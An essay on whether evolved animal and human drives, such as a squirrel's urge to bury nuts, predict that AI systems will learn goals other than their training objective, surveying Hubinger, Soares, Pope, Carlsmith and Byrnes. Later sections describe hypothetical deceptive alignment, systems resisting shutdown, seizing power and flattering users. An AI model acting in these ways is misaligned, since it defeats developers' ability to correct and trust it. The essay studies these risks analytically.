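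*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* applies a similar test to parents. If your children somehow got rid of their genomes, you probably wouldn't stop loving them. So parents do not love their children as a means of copying DNA, even though that love spread because it helped copy DNA.

The sceptic's question now has a fairly clear answer, at least for the young squirrel. Papineau's narrow functions and Neander's approach both imply that its urge is about something immediate rather than survival. Daniel Dennett has at times treated talk of aims as a tool for predicting behaviour, and the survival description is a poor tool because it doesn't predict that an animal will make covering movements over a nut lying in plain view on a bare floor. The claim that the squirrel's urge isn't aimed at survival is therefore about as factual as most claims in psychology. "To hide nuts" is a less exact description,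 because the evidence fits a wish to get a nut out of sight, a wish to tuck away any round object, and perhaps an urge simply to go through the movements, and there may be no fact about which of these is right.

### Selection of a trait and selection for a property

We can also ask whether there is a fact about what natural selection selects for. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem in 1984 with a child's toy, a tube containing balls of several sizes and partitions with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because their size, not their colour, let them through.

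Similarly, hearts pump and make a thumping noise. Selection favoured animals whose hearts thumped, but it was selection for pumping, since the noise didn't help the animals survive or reproduce.

Sober's distinction answers an objection from Jerry Fodor, a persistent critic of teleosemantics. Fodor argued that if flies and small dark specks always occur together, snapping at one is exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at the other, so selection can't determine which one the frog's signal is about. The reply is that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them causes the benefit.

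This doesn't fully settle the frog's case, because both properties contributed. The frog got food by responding to specks. Neander describes a hypothetical antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin and so increases the uptake of oxygen. This lets the animal climb to richer pasture, which improves its health and its chances of breeding. Selection favoured the gene for all these effects. Hunger is similar. There was selection for getting food, for having energy and for staying alive, and no single one of these is the target of selection.

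### Organisms as if they had one purpose

Some biologists think that the end of the sequence does have a special claim. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that Darwin's theory explains what adaptations are for as well as how they arise, and that the answer is to maximise fitness. He bases this on a result that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The increase in average fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in fitness:

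Δ*w* = var(*g*)

Here *w* is fitness relative to the population's average, and *g* is the heritable part of it. Suppose half of a population averages 1.8 offspring and the other half 2.2, and offspring inherit their parent's type exactly. The average is 2.0, so the relative fitnesses are 0.9 and 1.1, with a variance of 0.01. In the next generation the types make up 45% and 55% of the population, and the average is 0.45 × 1.8 + 0.55 × 2.2 = 2.02, which is 1% higher. A variance can't be negative, so selection on its own never lowers average fitness.

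The average can still fall for other reasons. Suppose the fitter type does better by being selfish, and its spread reduces everyone's number of offspring by 0.05. The average then falls to 1.97, below where it started. George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes directly, so such cases do not refute it, although biologists once thought they did. Fisher had attributed the rest of the change to a deteriorating environment, which here includes the neighbours. Gardner thinks this partial result is the important one, because it identifies the purpose individuals appear to serve. If they appeared to serve the good of the species, we would expect selfishness to decline, but it spreads.

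When relatives interact, personal fitness no longer works as the apparent purpose. Carriers of a gene for helping may do well because their relatives also carry it and help them, even though helping lowers the helper's own fitness. Gardner therefore restates the result in terms of inclusive fitness, which counts only the effects of an individual's own actions.

Alan Grafen has tried to make this more mathematically rigorous in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He compares a model of changing gene frequencies with a model of an individual choosing the best available strategy, and proves links between them. For example, if every individual already maximises its inclusive fitness, selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency, and no available variant could spread. The proofs assume, among other things, that the effects of social acts add together. They concern what behaviour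 achieves, and would apply equally to plants.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha asks when it makes sense to describe an organism as an agent, even in this "as if" sense. His main condition is unity of purpose: the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Most traits of most organisms seem to meet this condition, but some genes do not. In house mice, a male carrying one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype passes it to far more than half of his offspring, though males that inherit two copies die early or are sterile. That DNA spreads at the expense of the rest of the genome, and a mouse whose traits mostly evolved through such conflicts would not behave as if it had a single goal.

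An animal can have unity of purpose in Okasha's sense and still have conflicting motives. Hunger, lust and fear can push it towards different actions at the same time, although all three evolved because they raised fitness. So even if Gardner and Grafen are right, the fitness-maximising agent they describe is a summary of the animal's design and need not correspond to anything the animal wants.

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Rose Novick argues that every defence of giving selection the central place in biology depends on first treating adaptation as the field's "big question", which is a judgement about importance and not an empirical finding. A biologist more interested in why different species share a body plan could accept Fisher's theorem and see no reason to say that organisms have a purpose. Gardner's strongest answer is that, in practice, when a prediction based on fitness maximisation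 fails, researchers usually find that they had misunderstood something about the animal.

### Did evolution have an objective to miss?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that evolution selected particular traits and never optimised for fitness, which measures how strongly evolution favoured each trait. He is objecting to the claim, common among writers who use evolution as a warning about AI, that it "optimised" humans for inclusive fitness and got something else.

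Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 are light, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, and breeds from all the light ones, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The variant for lightness rises from 60% to 67.5% of the copies of the gene. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, and it would be odd to say the breeder was trying to produce fit ones. The calculation is the same if birds determine which moths breed.

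The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Peppered moths in England became darker when soot blackened the towns and lighter again when the air improved. Some bacteria produce a toxin along with its antidote, which gives them an advantage until every survivor is immune. Selection then favours bacteria that stop making the toxin, and later those that also stop making the antidote, until the whole population is vulnerable and making the toxin is an advantage again. Sotala concludes that people were never selected for one thing that they now fail to pursue. Selection favoured wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to protect them, among many other things, and most people still want all of these.

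Several philosophers of biology have made similar points about fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) considers four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory can be stated without the word "fitness". Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a long-standing split between those who define selection by differences in fitness and those who define it by the causal role of a trait. Sotala's argument fits the second approach.

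In a published reply, a critic who accepts most of Sotala's facts about evolution argues that the moth example omits a difference between breeding and natural selection. The breeder chooses a colour first, and fitness follows from that choice. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings, so survival and reproduction are better candidates than either colour for what selection favours. Another reply gives the hypothetical case of animals that move from a cold place to a warm one. Selection favours long fur at first and short fur later, but throughout it favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur". One could in principle extend such a rule to every situation an animal might meet, and it would then specify everything that fitness requires. No animal has that rule because the brain needed to follow it would be far too large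 and slow.

Sotala also points out that average fitness sometimes falls, as when bushes evolve into trees that shade one another and produce less fruit. Fisher's theorem, as Gardner reads it, accounts for this. Selection favoured taller plants at every step because they did better than their neighbours, but average fitness fell because the neighbours grew taller too, so selection can have a consistent direction even if populations don't end up better off.

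I'd put the remaining disagreement like this: a direction is less than a target.

 

Nobody was aiming at fitness, so strictly speaking, there was no target to miss. But the comparison with AI needs only the claim that selection favoured certain drives because of what they led to, and that the same drives now lead to something else. The critic argues that the comparison never relied on more than this, and that the claim can hold even if what is selected changes. When a program learns the board game Go by playing copies of itself, for example, a tactic may earn reward only until its opponents learn to counter it.

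Sotala accepts the claim in that form but rejects a stronger version, that the human record shows behaviour will by default depart from the original goal until it is almost unrecognisable. The critic argues that familiar motives can produce very unfamiliar actions once people can reason about how to satisfy them, as when an old fear of disease led to the eradication of smallpox. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to eradicate a disease, and that we can still understand a tribal warrior's values even where we don't share them. Both points seem right, and they leave open how large a departure to expect.

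Even "fitness" is less definite than it sounds. A contributor to *But, do you really fundamentally care that your kids have genomes?* observes that our ancestors' history is consistent both with selection for copying genomes and with selection for copying the relevant information in any form. In the past the two always occurred together, much as flies and specks did in Fodor's pond. If people could one day have descendants without DNA, we could not tell from biology whether those descendants counted toward fitness.

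### Does a drive's origin give anyone a reason to change?

Sexual desire evolved because it produced children, but nothing in the theory of functions supports the conclusion that using contraception is a kind of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics may all agree that a function alone doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. When they say that a heart is "supposed" to pump, they are describing its history.

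A drive's origin might matter in a less direct way. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. For example, most people believe they should help their own child before a stranger's. Selection would have favoured that belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that we find it obvious is poor evidence for it. Such an argument applies more easily to beliefs about what is good than to a liking for sugar, because a liking can't be mistaken. It may also undermine too much, since selection would equally have favoured the belief that pain is bad. And it doesn't support replacing our values with fitness, because a wish for as many descendants as possible would be just as suspect if selection had produced it.

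Knowing where a drive came from is most useful to people who already want something else. Learning that your appetite for sweet food evolved when sugar was scarce gives you a reason not to trust it in a supermarket, but only if you want to stay healthy. Learning what sex evolved for gives a couple who don't want children no comparable reason to distrust their desire for it.

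## The argument from evolved drives to the goals of trained systems

Writers on AI safety argue that since selection produced squirrels that want to bury nuts and people who want sugar and esteem, training an AI system for one thing might leave it wanting another. The details vary, but the argument usually runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured heritable traits only for their effects on fitness.
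2. It produced animals, including people, that want other things, such as sweet food and sex, which went with fitness in ancestral environments.
3. Gradient descent also responds only to results. It changes a network according to how its behaviour scores, whatever the network is aiming at.
4. So a trained system that has goals will probably want things that correlated with its training objective, rather than the objective itself.
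5. As the system becomes more capable, it will meet or create situations in which those things and the training objective come apart.

The first two premises hold up well, provided that premise 1 describes a direction of selection and not a target. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the same authors' online supplement, supports premise 3 with the observation that both processes make blind adjustments inside a system to get a required behaviour. Premise 4 is a prediction that doesn't follow from the first three, because they don't establish how often scoring by results produces the wrong goal.

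### Possible, likely or catastrophic

People draw conclusions of very different strengths from this argument. The weak conclusion is that a system's goals could differ from its training objective, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee that its goals are the ones its developers trained it for. This conclusion needs only premises 1 to 3 and a version of premise 4 with "could" in place of "will probably".

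The middle conclusion, that a mismatch is likely, depends on all of premise 4. It therefore requires some reason to think that whatever made selection produce proxies also operates in training. The further claim that the mismatch would affect what the system does also depends on premise 5.

According to the strong conclusion, the mismatch will be catastrophic. That takes at least three more premises:

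6. The system will pursue its goals over long periods and on a large scale, and will take power from people in order to do so.
7. People will be unable to stop or correct it.
8. The world it brings about will contain little that people value.

If someone is certain of the middle conclusion and gives each of these three claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, they should give the strong conclusion about a 51% chance (0.8³).

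### The cleaning robot

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Training might produce a network that does search, for example by planning, which they call a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

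Their model can be written in two lines:

*θ\** = the *θ* that maximises E[*T*(*π*(*θ*))]

*π*(*θ*) = the *π* that maximises *M*(*π*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the network's parameters, *π* its behaviour, *T* the training objective and *M* the network's own objective. Training selects parameters by how well the resulting behaviour scores on *T*, while the network selects behaviour by how well it scores on *M*. Two networks with different objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training. Singh and colleagues' bird simulation had the same two nested selection processes, with fitness in place of *T* and the bird's reward in place of *M*.

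Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a system with the wrong objective can score well, using the example of a robot trained to clean floors. Suppose the robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floors, so the robot scores well. But if it later gets the chance to scatter the dust again, it will, so that it can keep sweeping. They call this side-effect alignment, because a clean floor is a side effect of the robot pursuing its own objective.

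Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is then a means to that goal, and they call this instrumental alignment. The alignment lasts until the robot finds a better source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant.

A squirrel's urge to bury nuts is like a cleaning robot's desire to sweep, since burying nuts provides later meals as a side effect, just as sweeping cleans the floor. A person who has a baby for the pleasure of nurturing is more like a robot that cleans the floor to collect dust. A puppy might provide that pleasure without a baby, just as soil from a potted plant could provide dust without a cleaner floor. Sweetness doesn't fit either pattern exactly, because eating a ripe fig causes both the taste and the energy. Hubinger and colleagues' general definition still covers sweetness, since the definition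 requires only that something increase both the goal and the training objective.

A robot might also clean well because of a mistaken belief. If it wants as little matter as possible to exist, and believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, it will clean until it learns that the dirt still exists. This example supports premise 5 particularly well because better understanding makes the robot's behaviour worse.

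None of this shows that such goals are likely, but Hubinger and colleagues give separate reasons to think they are. One is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a system when a lamp is lit, and the only way to light it is to press a button and wait ten seconds. A system that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training scores only what the system does, so it can't favour the system with the right goal.

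Another reason is that a proxy saves the system work, just as a dislike of pain spares a child from working out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A proxy saves more calculation as the environment becomes more complex.

More varied training could separate the proxy from the objective. Hubinger and colleagues think that with enough of it, a system would probably have to represent the training objective, but it might do so without adopting that objective as its own goal. In their example, a system has the goal of reaching corner B of a grid, while training rewards corner A. There are five rounds, and developers can change the system only after the first two. If it goes to B at once, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A system that could predict this would behave well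 in training to keep its goal from being changed, which they call deceptive alignment.

### Abilities that outrun aims

Premise 5 is central to the version in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that a system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, and that its good behaviour will not carry over to those new situations. People got to the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering, but learning about fitness didn't make them pursue it.

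Soares imagines a company that trains a system in many games and simulated worlds. The system follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes much more capable. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still applies, because accurate beliefs help with almost any task, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because that would interfere with almost any goal.

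He explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing similarly pushes a system's goals towards those of its developers. This explanation is persuasive but limited. A planner has a reason to correct a false belief when it makes its plans fail, but its plans can succeed even if its goal is one its developers didn't intend.

But this shows only that greater ability won't correct a wrong goal, not that it will spoil a good one. A system that really wanted to follow instructions would presumably use its new abilities to follow them better. Soares therefore still needs premise 4, or some other reason to think that the earlier good behaviour was shallow.

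Critics have disputed both halves of Soares's comparison. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Beren Millidge's 2024 post, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, takes the opposite view to Soares. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists the post among the replies.

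Soares's view is also hard to test in advance. He expects systems to do well on many measures of alignment before the change, so he doesn't count their good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but that doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could some thresholds of ability that he hopes to recognise when he sees them. He acknowledges that it is inconvenient for his view to remain untested until it may be too late.

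### Squirrels, taste buds and flattery

*If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, uses squirrels to explain where the wrong goals would come from in trained systems. A squirrel could in principle hoard nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but it would need to understand winter, eating, mating and how they are connected. Squirrels had to survive winters before any brain capable of that existed, so selection favoured an urge to bury nuts. Its passage on taste buds makes the same point about people.

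The supplement argues that gradient descent also tends to reinforce whatever most easily improves behaviour straight away. A system might then acquire shallow drives while it is still simple and keep them once it can plan. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it fairly likely that a superintelligence trained by gradient descent would pass through such a stage, but they say their case doesn't depend on it.

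The squirrel comparison depends on urges coming before understanding, because selection had to work through an urge when no understanding was available. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that language models learn very early, from human writing, what people mean by words like "honesty". Knowing what honesty is doesn't make a system want to be honest, but training can at least draw on the concept.

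The supplement's main example from current AI is flattery. It reports that developers often reinforced language models for flattering users, and suggests that the models acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, comparable to the squirrel's urge to hoard. Some models kept flattering people at risk of psychosis, whereas a system that wanted to improve people's lives would praise them only when praise helped.

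The comparison between squirrels and models that flatter people is weaker than it looks. If human raters rewarded flattery, a model that flatters is doing what its training objective favoured, and the fault lies in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the training objective and what developers intend the outer alignment problem. Squirrels illustrate the inner alignment problem, which is a gap between the training objective and the system's own goal. A flattering model would be a similar case only if it kept flattering people where flattery no longer earned reward.

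### Versions that need no biology

The supplement also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the squirrel example. The training data don't distinguish between "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say you are being helpful", so a system could learn either. The data may even fit the second goal better. Suppose raters approve of 1,000 answers, of which 950 are helpful and 50 only sound helpful. The goal of winning approval fits all 1,000 rewards, while the goal of being helpful fits only 950.

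A system that aimed at approval because approval is its reward would be a reward-seeker. Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker, an AI system that aims at whatever gets its behaviour reinforced or selected. A reward-seeker would be more like an animal that wanted fitness than like a squirrel. It would contradict premise 4, but its developers would still have a system that aimed at something they hadn't intended.

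In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) propose a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They give three reasons why an unwanted goal might correlate well. Supervisors may share false beliefs, and so reward a system for being convincing rather than truthful. A system may learn a goal tied to the feedback process itself, such as raising the number a supervisor records. Some goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful across many tasks, so training may reinforce them in all of them.

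Here evolution appears only in a parenthesis, which compares such goals to the human desire for social approval. Showing that natural selection and training are very different would therefore hardly affect this version of the argument. Its weakness is that the same rule also favours the intended goal, which should correlate with reward too if the developers have done their job reasonably well. Ngo and colleagues accept that systems may learn good and bad goals together.

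### From a mismatch to a catastrophe

The strong conclusion depends largely on what a system would do with a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that many goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". People who plan ahead have a similar reason to stay alive. But a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to keep running just until the coffee arrives, so premise 6 requires goals with a much wider scope.

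Evolved drives give mixed evidence about how broad the goals of trained systems might be. Hunger ends with a meal, and most people want about two children. But Ngo and colleagues note that people evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and that many now seek it from strangers across the world or from future generations.

Soares supports premise 8 in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by arguing that the best outcome for a given goal is often extreme, and that similar goals can differ greatly at the extremes. A small mismatch could therefore become large once a system pursued its goal hard enough. He also considers the reply that an AI system would have to deal with other intelligent beings and win their trust, and so might become cooperative for the same reasons people did. He calls this wishful thinking but leaves his reasons for later.

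Carlsmith accepts that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough, but he denies that developers have to build such a system. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives could be quite strange as long as it refused in the situations it met. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no person would, but they can be reliable enough to use.

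The argument would then fail at premise 6. But a system that refuses only certain actions may look for loopholes. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that wants to be honest and to make money, and that finds profitable schemes that are honest only by its own slightly different standard. Carlsmith agrees that his reply doesn't remove this danger, and he would still consider it extremely dangerous to trust cleverer-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down power.

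### What kind of evidence evolution provides

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect their comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". As an existence proof, it needs only one real case to show that a process that scores only results can produce planners with other aims, but one case doesn't show that this is likely. The proof would be weaker if people turned out to aim at fitness after all, or if gradient descent differed from selection in a way that prevented such a result. A single trained system that clearly pursued a proxy would prove the same point without the biological case.

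A more ambitious reading treats evolution as a precedent. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist calls it our only example of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and thinks AI developers are on the same path. This argument generalises from one case. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a probability from very few trials, gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. One mismatch in one case therefore makes the next mismatch two-thirds likely.

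Even that figure assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the first, which critics deny. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training with a breeder's choices, and so starts from different precedents. The many drives of squirrels, mice and people aren't independent cases either, because the same process produced them all. The induction would be much weaker if a highly capable trained system kept to its objective in situations quite unlike its training. Carlsmith complains that pessimists tend to count bad behaviour in AI systems as evidence for their view, but not good behaviour as evidence against it.

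Evolution may instead just illustrate a mechanism. Selection produced proxies because information about fitness came too late, because animals had no concept of fitness, and because working out what promotes it would have taken too much effort. If the same conditions hold in training, we should expect proxies there too. This is the best support biology can give the middle conclusion. The case is weaker where the conditions fail, such as when a system already understands the objective as its goals form, or when its training is varied enough that every simple proxy scores badly. In the forest example, making it slightly easier to work out which fruits were rich was enough for selection to favor the more direct aim, so a small difference in conditions could decide which kind of goal emerges.

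## How far training an AI system resembles natural selection

Gradient descent and natural selection both favour whatever gets good results, regardless of what the network or the animal is aiming at. Anyone who wants to predict a trained system's aims from those of squirrels and people also has to know which differences between the two processes affect aims.

### Genomes and weights

Natural selection shapes brains indirectly, by making some of the genes that influence brain growth more common. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can carry at most 6 billion bits of information. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly a thousand connections each, or about 86 trillion in total. The genome therefore holds at most about one bit for every 14,000 connections. Genes can specify cell types, rough wiring and rules for learning, but most of the detail has to come from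 elsewhere, much of it from experience.

Training adjusts the connections themselves, because each parameter, or weight, in a neural network is roughly the strength of one connection. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and training adjusted them about 100,000 times. That is similar to the number of generations, perhaps 250,000, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But a generation of selection only makes some existing variants a little more common, and much of the change is due to luck. In one round of training, GPT-3 predicted about 3 million words and word fragments, and gradient descent used the errors to calculate a change to every parameter.

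Selection also gets very little information from each animal, because a whole life yields only one number, the count of its offspring. Training on text provides a correction for every word. Training by reward provides less, since a system may take hundreds of steps on a task and receive one score at the end, which doesn't show which steps earned it. This is closer to selection, where a monkey's number of grandchildren doesn't show which of its meals helped produce them. In this respect, training resembles selection more at the reward stage than at the text stage, and the resemblance increases when developers reward systems for longer tasks.

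### A fast learner inside a slow one

Pope thinks the most important difference is that evolution involves two learning processes, one inside the other. Animals learn throughout their lives, and selection then slightly changes the genes of the next generation. In most species, whatever the animals learned disappears when they die. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second. At that rate, it updates about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation, in which selection updates the genes once.

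Through culture, people can pass on some of what they learn. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This assumes that one update of a brain gathers as much information as one round of selection, and he thinks it probably gathers more. On his account, human abilities improved so suddenly because culture preserved some of what brains had already been learning quickly but had almost entirely lost at death.

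AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than to test millions of small ones. Pope also points to experiments with two-level training. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer process, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning. He says that to repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose reward doesn't include what the developer wants, give it about a billion times as much learning as the outer process, and never intervene. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which makes its accidents irrelevant to other carmakers.

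Pope accepts that AI abilities could still grow very quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they collect their own new training data. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Pope describes these same mechanisms in human culture, where people work out how to teach others and create material to teach their children. The likeness is real, but it doesn't answer Pope's point about size, which is that AI systems have no untapped billionfold advantage. This part of the dispute is about how fast abilities grow, so it bears more on when a wrong goal would start to matter than on whether a system has one.

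Pope's other argument, about goals, is that comparing modern people with their Pleistocene ancestors gives no evidence about how one trained system will behave when its situation changes. People who use evolution as a warning often treat the savannah as training and the modern city as where the trained system is used. But a modern child never lived on the savannah. She grows up among sweets and screens, and her brain learns from the rewards it gets there. She and a child of 50,000 years ago are two learners with similar starting points and different training.

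That conclusion is too strong. Some preferences, such as a newborn's liking for sugar, need hardly any training, and selection shaped them in conditions that have since changed. Adults also meet new conditions after most of their learning is done. The people in Hall's trial ate more on an ultra-processed diet, and the Efe took up tobacco when it reached them. In both cases, an already trained creature pursued a proxy in new surroundings. These cases are milder than the example of contraception, because a person who eats too much for two weeks still wants roughly what they wanted before.

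### A person's own learning as the comparison

If Pope is right about the two levels, gradient descent is more like one brain learning over a lifetime than like natural selection. Inborn rewards such as sweetness and company then correspond to the reward that developers choose, and an adult's values to the trained system's goals. Evolution corresponds to the developers, or to the whole field of AI research, which tries one design after another.

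This version of the comparison is more encouraging, because people come to value many of the things that rewarded them. A child who enjoys the company of others usually grows up wanting friends, not just something that happened to accompany friendship in the playground. If trained systems are similar, their goals should be close to what developers rewarded.

Adults don't generally try to get as much reward as possible. Many people believe heroin would feel better than anything else in their lives but refuse to try it, because they expect they would then neglect their work and their children. People who take semaglutide pay to make food less rewarding. So what people value still differs from what would maximise their reward, and differs much more from what would maximise their fitness. A trained system could likewise have goals that differ both from its training objective and from what its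 developers intended.

This is probably because reward strengthens whatever a learner was doing when the reward came. Someone who has never taken heroin has no learned craving for it, even if they have read about it. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains electrically. Some pressed it thousands of times a day, but only after they had felt the effect. This suggests that an AI system's goals depend partly on what it happens to try during training. A system may never develop the goal of tampering with its score if it never finds a way to do so, but one that finds a way early may learn to look for others.

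People can also acquire aims that are far removed from anything that rewarded them. Some devote their careers to preventing disasters that might happen centuries after their deaths, though they have no inborn reward for succeeding at this. They arrived at the aim through reasoning and through ideas that other people developed over thousands of years. A reward can therefore be a poor guide to the eventual aims of a learner that can reason, even if the reward shaped everything it valued at first.

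### Inborn signals and learned content

Steven Byrnes has worked out this version of the comparison in most detail. He divides the brain into two parts, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how they will turn out. It begins life knowing very little. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which produce reflexes and the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from.

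The steering subsystem processes some sensory input itself. Its superior colliculus can detect faces, movement and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene, or before a young animal has learned what a face is. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a reputation, so it is hard to see how it could make someone feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist they admire.

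Byrnes proposes that the brain learns, through prediction, to connect inborn signals to concepts that genes could not have specified. In his account, circuits called Thought Assessors each learn to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as an impending reward, laughter or goosebumps. Each assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Inputs that help predict the signal grow stronger, and the rest weaken. In his most developed example, a baby laughs when an inborn circuit detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as being tickled. The matching assessor learns which situations come before laughter, and over the years these come to include jokes and awkward silences.

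Several findings fit the proposal. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect most of the species-specific detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the area where flies learn associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, which shows that a brain can compute rewards from its own memories. None of these findings tests the assessors directly, and the essay calls the theory far from validated in its details.

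The essay also says that differences in steering explain why people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's experiments with isolated squirrels suggest that burying nuts takes little learning. This fits Byrnes's account, since he assigns inborn actions to the steering subsystem, but it means that the first time a squirrel buries a nut is poor evidence about systems that learn their behaviour.

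On this account, the steering subsystem rewards proxies such as food, warmth, play and company instead of survival or reproduction. AI developers face a similar problem if they cannot write down a reward for kindness. Human kindness seems to depend on inborn social rewards that nobody has yet described precisely, and a system trained with a cruder reward might not become kind. Byrnes thinks developers could learn from the brain how to design better rewards.

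This matters most for the kind of AI he expects, which would keep learning by trial and error, as people do. He doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, and he concedes that if he is wrong, his model of the brain may have little bearing on AI safety.

Byrnes also reviewed the dispute between Soares and his critics, in "Sharp Left Turn" discourse, and concluded that each side has a different kind of training in mind. The critics' optimism fits systems that learn mostly from people and do work that people can check, while the pessimists' fear fits systems that make their own discoveries, far beyond what anyone can check. Evidence from the world will correct the beliefs of such systems, but nothing will correct their goals. Distinguishing these two kinds of training seems better than asking whether AI training in general is like evolution.

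### The missing concept

Our ancestors could not have wanted inclusive fitness, because they had no concept of it. According to *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay posted online, this is the most important difference between evolution and gradient descent. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model based on people's ratings of its answers.) Evolution had no simple way to make people care more about fitness, but a language model already has some internal representation of kindness, so training might strengthen the model's tendency to act on it.

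The essay's central claim is that reward strengthens whatever inside the model actually produced the approved answer. A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a model's tendency to give a certain answer is

*uk* + *va*

where *k* is how active its representation of kindness is, *a* is how active its representation of the raters' approval is, and *u* and *v* are the strengths of the connections from each to the answer. If developers reward the answer, gradient descent increases *u* in proportion to *k* and *v* in proportion to *a*. Suppose a prompt makes the model speak as a kind character, so that *k* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.1. Then *u* grows nine times as much as *v*. If the model is instead working out what the raters want to hear, with *k* at 0.1 and *a* at 0.9, the same reward for the same answer mostly strengthens the wrong connection.

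The essay therefore recommends doing this part of the training early, before a model can work out the answers its trainers want. It also recommends aiming for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, instead of kindness, because a slightly wrong idea of kindness could have terrible results in a very powerful system. The essay acknowledges that what a model says about kindness may not match the representation that guides its behaviour, and that the whole idea may fail.

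In the comments below the essay, one reader objects that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. That number is a very good proxy for fitness, far better than sweetness or status, so if having a concept were enough, selection should have made grandchildren people's main aim. The commenter finds it a little nicer to imagine two grandchildren than none, but worse to imagine a hundred, and says that the desire to read books influences an ordinary day much more.

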